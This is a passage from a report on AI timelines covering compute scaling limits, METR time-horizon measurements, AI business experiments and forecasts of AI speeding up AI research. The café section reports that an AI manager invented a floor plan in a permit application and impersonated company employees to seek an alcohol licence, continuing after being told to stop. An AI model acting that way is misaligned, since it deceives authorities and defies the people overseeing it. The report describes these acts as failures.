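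### Power, chips, data and time

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training used, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. It considered four limits on the size of a run separately.

| Limit | Largest run it would allow by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
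| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the training run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

That conclusion assumed fourfold growth a year, and the present fivefold rate would overshoot the study's figure. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ for the largest models of 2026. Four more years of fivefold growth would bring the first number to about 3 × 10²⁹ and the second to about 8 × 10²⁹. From these starting points, growth of between 3.5-fold and 4.5-fold a year would be enough to reach the study's figure.

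**Electric power.** Epoch AI based its estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained on 16,000 chips that drew about 27 megawatts. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 5,000 times larger. By 2030, chips should be about four times more efficient, and less precise arithmetic should halve the power needed again. Training for three times as long would cut it to a third. Together, these savings reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI expected single sites to supply 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, so a run of this size would probably have to be spread over several sites.

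Power for AI has grown quickly since then. The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, and developers can build a site of that size in about two years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI computing worldwide drew tens of gigawatts in July 2026, comparable to New York state's power use. If the United States accounts for about half of that, as Epoch AI assumes in its projections, its AI power use is ahead of the study's projected path, from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 30 in 2030.

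Further growth will be harder to power. Todd estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 at current sales, so another tenfold increase would take 40%. Companies could afford this because electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, and they can build gas and solar plants in under two years. Getting more power from the grid takes longer. When Epoch AI did its study, new power plants waited about five years for a connection and transmission lines took about ten years to complete, so a company that wants much more grid power in 2030 would need to have requested it already.

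**Chip production.** The 2024 study projected that output of AI chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year. The main bottlenecks were advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the fast memory itself. Capacity to make the processors looked plentiful. The roughly two million leading Nvidia chips expected in 2024 needed only about 5% of the capacity of one advanced production line at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all such chips.

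According to Todd, AI chips now take about half of TSMC's most advanced capacity, so after one more doubling, output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. The factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. Todd thinks that even at maximum production, ASML might supply only enough machines for chip output to grow by 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, computing power would then grow by about 50% a year. A war over Taiwan would make this limit far worse, but trillions of dollars in AI revenue might loosen it, since TSMC has invested only about $150 billion in the past five years.

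Few signs of such a slowdown have appeared so far. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is well below the sixfold growth of 2023, but Epoch AI finds no statistically significant evidence that growth has slowed further. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of Google's own AI chips shipped through the manufacturer Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

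**Training data.** The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, roughly 30 times the largest known training set in 2024. Developers usually increase model size and data together, so 30 times the data supports a model 30 times larger, trained with about 900 times the compute. That comes to 8 × 10²⁸ operations, which is below the study's target. Images and video could make up the difference, but Epoch AI was very unsure how much a model can learn from them, which is why its estimate for data has such a wide range.

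The biggest change since 2024 is that models now generate much of their own training material. A developer gives a model a large set of mathematical problems, keeps the solutions that a computer can confirm, and trains the next model on them. This has worked very well in mathematics and programming. It is harder in business strategy or management, where nobody can quickly check an answer. This kind of training also can't keep growing as fast as it did at first, because it used a tiny share of training compute in 2024 and, by Todd's account, now uses more than half. It can now grow only about as fast as total training compute.

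Two forum posts are more pessimistic. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that the largest models of 2028 could use 4.5 times as much data as they will have. *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities the model already had. If that is right, generated problems can't replace fresh text for long. The mathematical results of 2026 count against a strong version of this claim, since AI solved problems whose answers could not have been in its training data.

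**Time.** A network's layers must run in sequence, and its weights must be updated before the next batch of data. This causes delays that adding chips can't remove, amounting to a few hundred millionths of a second per layer in a very large cluster. The delays wouldn't stop training runs from growing until the runs reached about 15 times the study's target or more, so they don't matter much for 2030.

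The length of training runs will reach an economic limit sooner. A company that trains one model for more than about nine months would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. According to Epoch AI, training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and will reach nine months around 2027, give or take two years. After that, more compute has to come from using more chips at once.

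In 2025 a leading training run used about 2.5% of the world's AI computing power while it ran. Total capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a run that grows fivefold a year needs a larger share each time. Longer runs make up part of the difference until 2027. After that the share has to double every year, reaching around 40% by late 2030. That is the largest share Epoch AI thought a single run could get, and it exceeds the share that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used for everything in 2025. Fivefold growth might just last until 2030, but it's hard to see how it could continue for another two years unless chip production speeds up.

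### Would slower growth mean slow progress?

A slowdown in compute would matter less if researchers could keep improving algorithms anyway. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what happens if they can't. They measure progress by time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. In their model, time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve according to a standard formula from the economics of research:

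rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute spent on experiments. A larger β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster, and a larger λ means extra experiments help more. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If compute for experiments grows half as fast, algorithms also improve half as fast. Time horizon has grown exponentially alongside compute, and under the model its growth rate halves too.

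Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each containing models of different sizes trained by the same methods. Within each family, time horizon rose with training compute along a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Two families aren't much evidence, and the researchers don't treat the result as decisive.

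Under OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model projects that AI will complete one-month tasks half the time by 2033, four years later than if the trend continued. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require falls in the period of slower growth.

A substantial slowdown therefore follows if compute for experiments is what limits research, which the model assumes from the start. The model excludes Todd's other possibility, that AI researchers find better algorithms with the chips they already have, so we can't use it to determine which of the two will happen.

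In the model, if compute growth fell from threefold a year, Todd's figure for the total available to AI, to the 50% a year that ASML might allow, two years of progress at the old rate would take a little over five. Todd similarly estimates five to seven years if growth in compute and research staff both slow dramatically. *Slowdown After 2028* gives a more pessimistic forecast, in which the amount of scaling seen in the roughly six years since ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. In all these cases, models keep improving through the 2030s.

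Todd's probabilities allow for this middle course, although the article's focus on two outcomes obscures it. He gives about 40% to transformative AI within the next few years, 30% to a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else, and warns that these numbers can move by 25 points depending on the day. If AI is close to AGI by 2030, moderate progress would be enough to reach it a few years later. A slowdown would delay AGI by decades only if a lot remained to be done.

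### Political limits

Governments and voters could slow AI development before physical limits do. *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation, a shift in investor sentiment, and shortages of chips or power among the most credible reasons for growth to fall below its trend.

Local opposition can restrict access to power and building sites. In November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot on the subject, and CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states. A local ban usually moves a project elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, is a planned user of a site in the United Arab Emirates that would have the computing power of two million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, according to Epoch AI. But each move causes delay, and if many places refuse, developers will be left with sites where the grid is weak or permits are slow.

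US chip rules mainly affect who reaches a milestone first. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have required a licence since 19 November 2026. This closes one way Chinese developers rented chips they couldn't import. Their domestic alternative is still small. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. The rule takes no chips away from the leading American companies, so it does little to delay the first AGI if one of them builds it. It could even speed them up if weaker Chinese competition leaves more chips for American buyers.

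In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called for legislation that would, among other things, make the leading companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If they produced one such model a year, four waits would add eight to twelve months by the end of 2030, or less if they used the time for other work. The waits would slow progress proportionally much more if AI began to speed up its own development. A 90-day wait would halve the pace of a company that could otherwise produce a new generation every three months. No government has adopted the proposal, and Amodei opposes a general pause.

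### Why a feasible date can be too early

A forecast of what is technically feasible gives the earliest date something could happen if somebody chose to do it. Epoch AI's figure of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is a forecast of this kind, because Epoch AI left open in its 2024 study whether any company would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars the cluster would cost.

Companies often have good reasons not to train the largest model they can. OpenAI could have put more compute into GPT-5, but training would have taken longer, and competitors were close behind. Serving customers also takes chips that could be used for training, and Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Using chips for customers delays the current training run, but the revenue may pay for a larger one later.

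Separate estimates of each limit also don't show their combined effect. A company needs chips, power, permits and money at the same place and time, so the slowest of them sets the date. Feasibility estimates can also be too cautious. Epoch AI assumed that nobody would build power plants beyond what utilities and analysts already expected, but companies have strong reasons to build more.

Even without setbacks, a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, and a long training run takes another nine months. A developer therefore has to commit to a new site by about the beginning of 2028 for a model to finish training there by the end of 2030.

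## How long a task AI can finish, and what that measure leaves out

Effective compute measures what goes into a model, but forecasters also need to measure what the model can do. Many use the time horizon, which the testing group METR introduced in 2025.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, combined two existing sets of tasks with 66 short new ones and timed people with relevant expertise as they attempted them. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, METR counts it as a four-hour task.

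An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR checks the attempts for cheating and fits a curve that relates success to task length:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to finish the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

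The preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, measured in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about three. Those two points imply a β of roughly 0.84, which would give a 99% horizon of about four minutes. That last number is only an illustration, because METR has too few very short tasks to measure 99% reliability. But it helps explain why Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% a low bar.

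A 16-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts help only with the mixed group.

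### Results and error bars

METR (2026) enlarged its task set to 228 in January and recalculated how quickly the horizon doubles.

| Models included | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (interval 107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 89 days |

METR corrected a fitting error in March, so these are not its final figures, but in July Wiblin still put the recent doubling time at about four months. The choice of tasks makes some difference. On the older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131.

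Estimates of the horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was five hours and 20 minutes, with an interval from just under three hours to just over 12. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from five to 66. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and few remain. It now calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

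The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

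*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which remains untested, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

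*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's results with a new set that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially. Other estimates for the newest models are less direct. Benjamin Todd, for example, inferred a time horizon of 30 to 40 hours from Anthropic's internal index of model ability. Early in 2026, a METR researcher guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the horizon would pass 100 hours on software tasks like METR's by the end of the year.

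### Extrapolating to 2030

The end of 2030 is 56 months from the start of May 2026. If the horizon doubles every seven months, as it did on average from 2019, it will double eight times in that period, growing by a factor of 256. If it doubles every four months, it will double 14 times, growing by a factor of about 16,000. The table applies both rates to the Mythos preview's horizon, counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

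| Success rate | May 2026 | End of 2030, doubling every 7 months | End of 2030, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 4,100 hours, about 2 working years | 260,000 hours, about 130 working years |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 800 hours, about 5 working months | 51,000 hours, about 25 working years |

The starting point matters much less than the doubling time. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the starting point is 1.2 doublings, which moves any forecast date by five to eight months. The choice between two doubling times, both taken from real data, changes the result for 2030 by a factor of 64.

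None of these horizons clearly equals AGI. METR's tasks cover a small part of intellectual work, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A model could have a two-year horizon in programming and a one-day horizon in negotiation. Very long horizons are also hard to interpret. METR counts work as one task only if it can't be split trivially into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems are still one-hour tasks. No human baseline exists for a 130-year task, and an organisation would divide such a project among many people. Forecasters who use the measure, including the AI Futures Project, therefore have to assume what horizon AI needs to take over a given job, and their forecast date depends on that assumption.

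### Is the trend faster than exponential?

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. If instead each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, and the horizon would become infinite in 2029.

An AI could sensibly be said to have an infinite horizon if it no longer fell behind people as tasks got longer. Someone who can run a one-year project can often run a two-year one, because they notice their mistakes and fix them, and an AI that did this as well as people do would keep up with them. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post, looks for signs of this in how steeply success falls with task length. In the discussion, a defender of the idea says that the data make an infinite horizon at a finite date plausible but are too noisy to extrapolate from directly.

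In March 2025, METR found that a plain exponential fitted the growth in time horizons much better than a curve that becomes infinite, but that test ended before most of the fast growth. The shorter doubling times since then could come from steady acceleration or from a single change of pace around 2024, when companies began training models to reason. *METR Time Horizons*, another forum post, favours a single change and estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It expects slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute and can't expand so quickly.

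Part of the change may also come from how the time horizon is measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A jump from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. Models moved through the two-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, which would have made progress look faster than it was. This can't explain all of the change, because the horizon has also doubled about every four months above that range. On METR's January figures, it rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to over five hours for Opus 4.5, released nine months later.

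*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues more generally that scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. Units of time are equal, but each doubling of task length may not be an equal step in ability. If that's right, "faster than exponential" reflects the choice of measure as much as the models' progress. The evidence so far fits a single change of pace at least as well as continuing acceleration. Distinguishing the two would require data on tasks longer than 16 hours, where METR's measurements are least reliable.

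### Tidy tasks and real work

The main objection to the time horizon is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences. A program scores every task, so there is little room for value judgements. The tasks involve no other agents, few require using a scarce resource efficiently, and very few penalize mistakes. METR also found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse when reviewers judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

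The people METR timed were also new to each project. Wiblin thinks an employee who knows the software well might sometimes finish in a tenth of the time. A 16-hour horizon could be under two hours if measured against that employee.

Data from inside AI companies roughly support this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work is therefore around two hours or a little more, about a tenth of what METR-style tests would suggest. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

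The gap is wider at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes on OpenAI's tasks, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and nine minutes on Google's. He puts the benchmark-based estimate at nearly nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

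But OpenAI's figures also show fast progress. In March, agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed a larger share of tasks twice as long. At 23% reliability, the horizon on real research work more than doubled in seven months. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they may have chosen harder ones as the agents improved, which would mean progress was even faster. Naam is right about the level of ability, but his case for slow growth is weaker because it depends on the 80% threshold and only a few months of data.

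### AI managers in a simulation, a café and a shop

Running a business tests much of what METR's tasks leave out. The first of several experiments Wiblin reviews is Vending-Bench 2, which gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine and asks it to make as much money as possible. A year before his July review, models finished with about $1,000, and the best now make about $10,000. The designers think a good human player could make over $60,000. The winning strategy is odd, since it involves talking suppliers down until the stock is almost free. Some recent models also do worse because their developers trained them to behave more ethically.

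AI Village gives a group of models real projects, such as raising money for charity or organising an event. The models have raised $2,000, attracted 23 people to a gathering in a San Francisco park, and recruited 39 participants for an experiment they designed. Earlier models lost track of what they were doing and needed people to step in. Current ones do better but spend too much time planning. The models and the technical setup have changed during the project, so its results can't be used to measure precisely how fast models are improving.

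Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in business settings, went further and put AI systems in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager, Mona, supervises two baristas over Slack. It arranged electricity and broadband and applied to the police for permission to put tables outside, but it made up the floor plan in the application. It also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence and, when told to stop, tried again under another employee's name. Mona sometimes misses the deadline for ordering food, and it once ordered 120 eggs even though the café has no way to cook them.

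By the time of Wiblin's review, the café had sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries, but its bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The shop, run by a Claude-based system called Luna, went from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Luna handles daily operations fairly well but does almost no long-term strategic planning.

The losses are weak evidence by themselves, because most new cafés run by people also fail and neither business has a comparable human-run one to measure it against. The mistakes are more informative, because a human manager who handled Swedish bureaucracy as well as Mona did would be unlikely to invent a floor plan or buy eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

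AI systems get mixed results on office work. OpenAI's GDPval consists of well-defined tasks from 44 professions. In September 2025, judges preferred the best models' work to a professional's about 40% of the time. In July 2026, they preferred the professional's work to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, although by then the judges were AI systems. AA-Briefcase involves about a month of work in fields such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files and people who want different things. Fable, the best model on it, fully completed a task only about 3% of the time. Models have improved at messy work, but nobody has a common scale for comparing it with tidy work, so we can't tell whether the gap in their performance is narrowing.

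### The case against scaling present methods

Some researchers think this gap reflects a fault in the design of language models. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that a model that writes one token at a time is bound to go wrong over long stretches. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that n tokens all stay on course is:

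(1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate is one in a thousand per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of staying correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has almost none. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but current agents often do, by rereading their work or running a test. Even if the formula held exactly, halving the error rate would double the length a model can manage, so the limit wouldn't be fixed. Wiblin gives a similar explanation for the arrival of useful coding agents, which is that errors at each step became rare enough that handing over a long task saved time.

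LeCun's other argument has held up better. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed systems that learn an internal model of the world, predict the results of their actions, and use those predictions to plan. He thinks text alone is a poor way to acquire such a model. The mistake about Mona's eggs looks like the kind he has in mind, though a bigger language model might not make it.

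Many researchers shared his doubts in 2025. In a survey for a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up present methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This view doesn't imply a date, since a respondent who expected a new method within three years could have held it and still forecast AGI by 2030. Methods have also changed since the survey, as companies have put far more compute into reinforcement learning. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that AI researchers generally expect bigger computing clusters alone to produce AGI.

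### The proofs of 2026 and fields without quick checks

The proofs of autumn 2026 are the best evidence that language models can produce deep new ideas. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that any method for solving a puzzle called 3-SAT needs, in the worst case, a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. In 3-SAT, a solver must set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list of three-part conditions holds. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* describes how an internal Claude model found the core of a faster method without human input. The result also raises the standard that quantum algorithms for such problems have to beat.

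A month later, AI wrote proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The question is whether two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, differ in how hard they are to compute. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly, and the proofs show that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. In *AI #196*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge also proved the Riemann hypothesis. Claude has since cut that proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000.

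In July, Wiblin was a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics. The best result he could discuss was the disproof of a geometry conjecture. Five months later, these models can clearly sustain a very long argument.

Mathematics, however, is unusually easy to check. The proof checker Lean accepts or rejects a formal proof automatically, so a model can learn from thousands of attempts. A café manager gets one attempt, which takes months, and may never learn whether the strategy or the rent decided the outcome. The proofs therefore leave much of LeCun's argument about the physical world unanswered, and they don't show whether a model can judge a plan that no program can score.

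That depends on how far training in fields where answers are easy to check improves other abilities, and there is little evidence on this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to verify. METR's November update included such work. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

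Yet METR describes the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Judgement is improving, though it remains far behind mathematical proof. Some of the improvement may carry over from mathematics and code, and some may come from training directly on judgement tasks, but companies don't publish enough for outsiders to tell how much each contributes.

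The answer matters less if the test for AGI consists of exams and software tasks than if it requires AI to outperform professionals in every non-physical occupation, including management. AI research falls somewhere between the two. A program can measure whether a change to a training method lowers the loss, but deciding which line of research should get the next six months of computing time is more like running the café.

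## AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies build their models largely by writing code and running experiments, and AI now does part of both. If AI speeds up that work, the next model arrives sooner and can do more of the work of building its successor. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), in some economic models this loop could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months.

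Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research. If the next improvement of the same size takes twice as much research, models keep improving at a steady pace. If it takes only one and a half times as much, each improvement takes less time than the last. If it takes three times as much, each improvement takes longer than the last. Even a loop that is slowing down could matter for a 2030 forecast, because four years at double speed would bring as much progress as eight years at the old speed.

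### Coding uplift and a worked forecast

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has built a simulation of this loop called the AI Futures Model. The model's first major milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This requires less than AGI because it covers only one occupation. In the model, automated coding speeds up AI research, which then leads to AI that can do other intellectual work.

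The model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate when the milestone would arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say this method has huge weaknesses because the required horizon and the shape of the trend are both uncertain. Since August they have given most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. They also run a version of the model based on AI companies' revenue.

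An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the authors extrapolate uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds. The simplest version assumes that this part grows exponentially:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put uplift at 2 in August 2026, the target at 20 and the doubling time at five months. AI's contribution therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19, or 4.25, doublings, which is about 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. The table shows results for other inputs.

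| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Target uplift | Months needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 42 | Early 2030 |
| 1.2 | 10 months | 20 | 66 | Early 2032 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 | Spring 2027 |

The target makes little difference, since using the full model's median of 32 adds only four months. The doubling time matters much more, but the evidence for it is poor. It comes mainly from two surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part that AI adds therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. This estimate was lengthened to about 3.5 months because the model in the second survey, Mythos Preview, was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo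 then chose five months, partly in deference to researchers who think uplift is growing more slowly.

Lifland and colleagues argue that staff probably exaggerate how much AI speeds them up, but that this doesn't affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration has grown. That is true if people overstate AI's contribution by the same proportion each time. Some of the apparent growth could also come from comparing different groups and averages, because the first figure is a median from a group of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey.

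A reader of the AI Futures Project's August post raised the more basic objection that making human coders faster doesn't show that AI can work without them. If AI did 95% of the coding instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, uplift would be exactly 20, but the company would still need people for the last 5%. The full model includes the assumption that AI will eventually do all coding tasks. The share it can do follows an S-shaped curve, and the modellers set the curve's ceiling above 100% because they think it unrealistic that people will always be better at some important coding tasks. That seems reasonable in the long run, but the last few per cent could still take years.

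The full model also includes automation's effect on the pace of research, so the doubling time of uplift shrinks as AI takes over more tasks. Kokotajlo's final median in August was November 2027, half a year earlier than the simple calculation gives. He got similar dates from time horizons, uplift and revenue, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But he chose the parameters for all three methods, and the authors concede they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views.

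### How the dates have moved

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By the time they published, their forecasts had already moved later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030.

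The project released the AI Futures Model at the end of December 2025. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group expected autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, which it described as a delay of about three years. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their views had shifted gradually. To reduce confusion, they also changed the model's default settings from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's. Some news articles from late 2026 repeat the January figures, although the group has revised its forecasts three times since.

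| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder | Lifland's median | Halstead's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | None published |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | None published |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. METR's revised tasks and newly tested models suggested faster growth in time horizons, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that reduction alone brings the date forward by about six months, more than a third of the total change.

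The August medians are very uncertain. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance by January 2027 and 90% by April 2030, but Lifland's 90% date was October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought his model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. All three forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also check their forecasts by comparing real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they first put progress at 65% of the scenario's pace and later raised this to about 75%. Their August estimate was 70% to 90%. In the scenario, the Automated Coder arrives about 21 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, it would take 28 months and arrive in mid-2027.

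An average like this can hide a shortfall in uplift, the part that drives the loop. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, pointed out that in the February grading, uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Uplift was the measure furthest behind, while benchmark scores and data centre construction accounted for much of the better overall result. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The team also says the uplift figure looks so low partly because it has revised down its estimate of where uplift started.

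### Trials, surveys and company figures

METR has run the most careful tests of how AI affects coding speed. For the first test, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

In a follow-up, newer models did speed developers up, by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the true figure was probably higher, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. Many developers now also run several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task took. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable, so researchers have lost their best check on self-reported speedups just as these have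 become very large.

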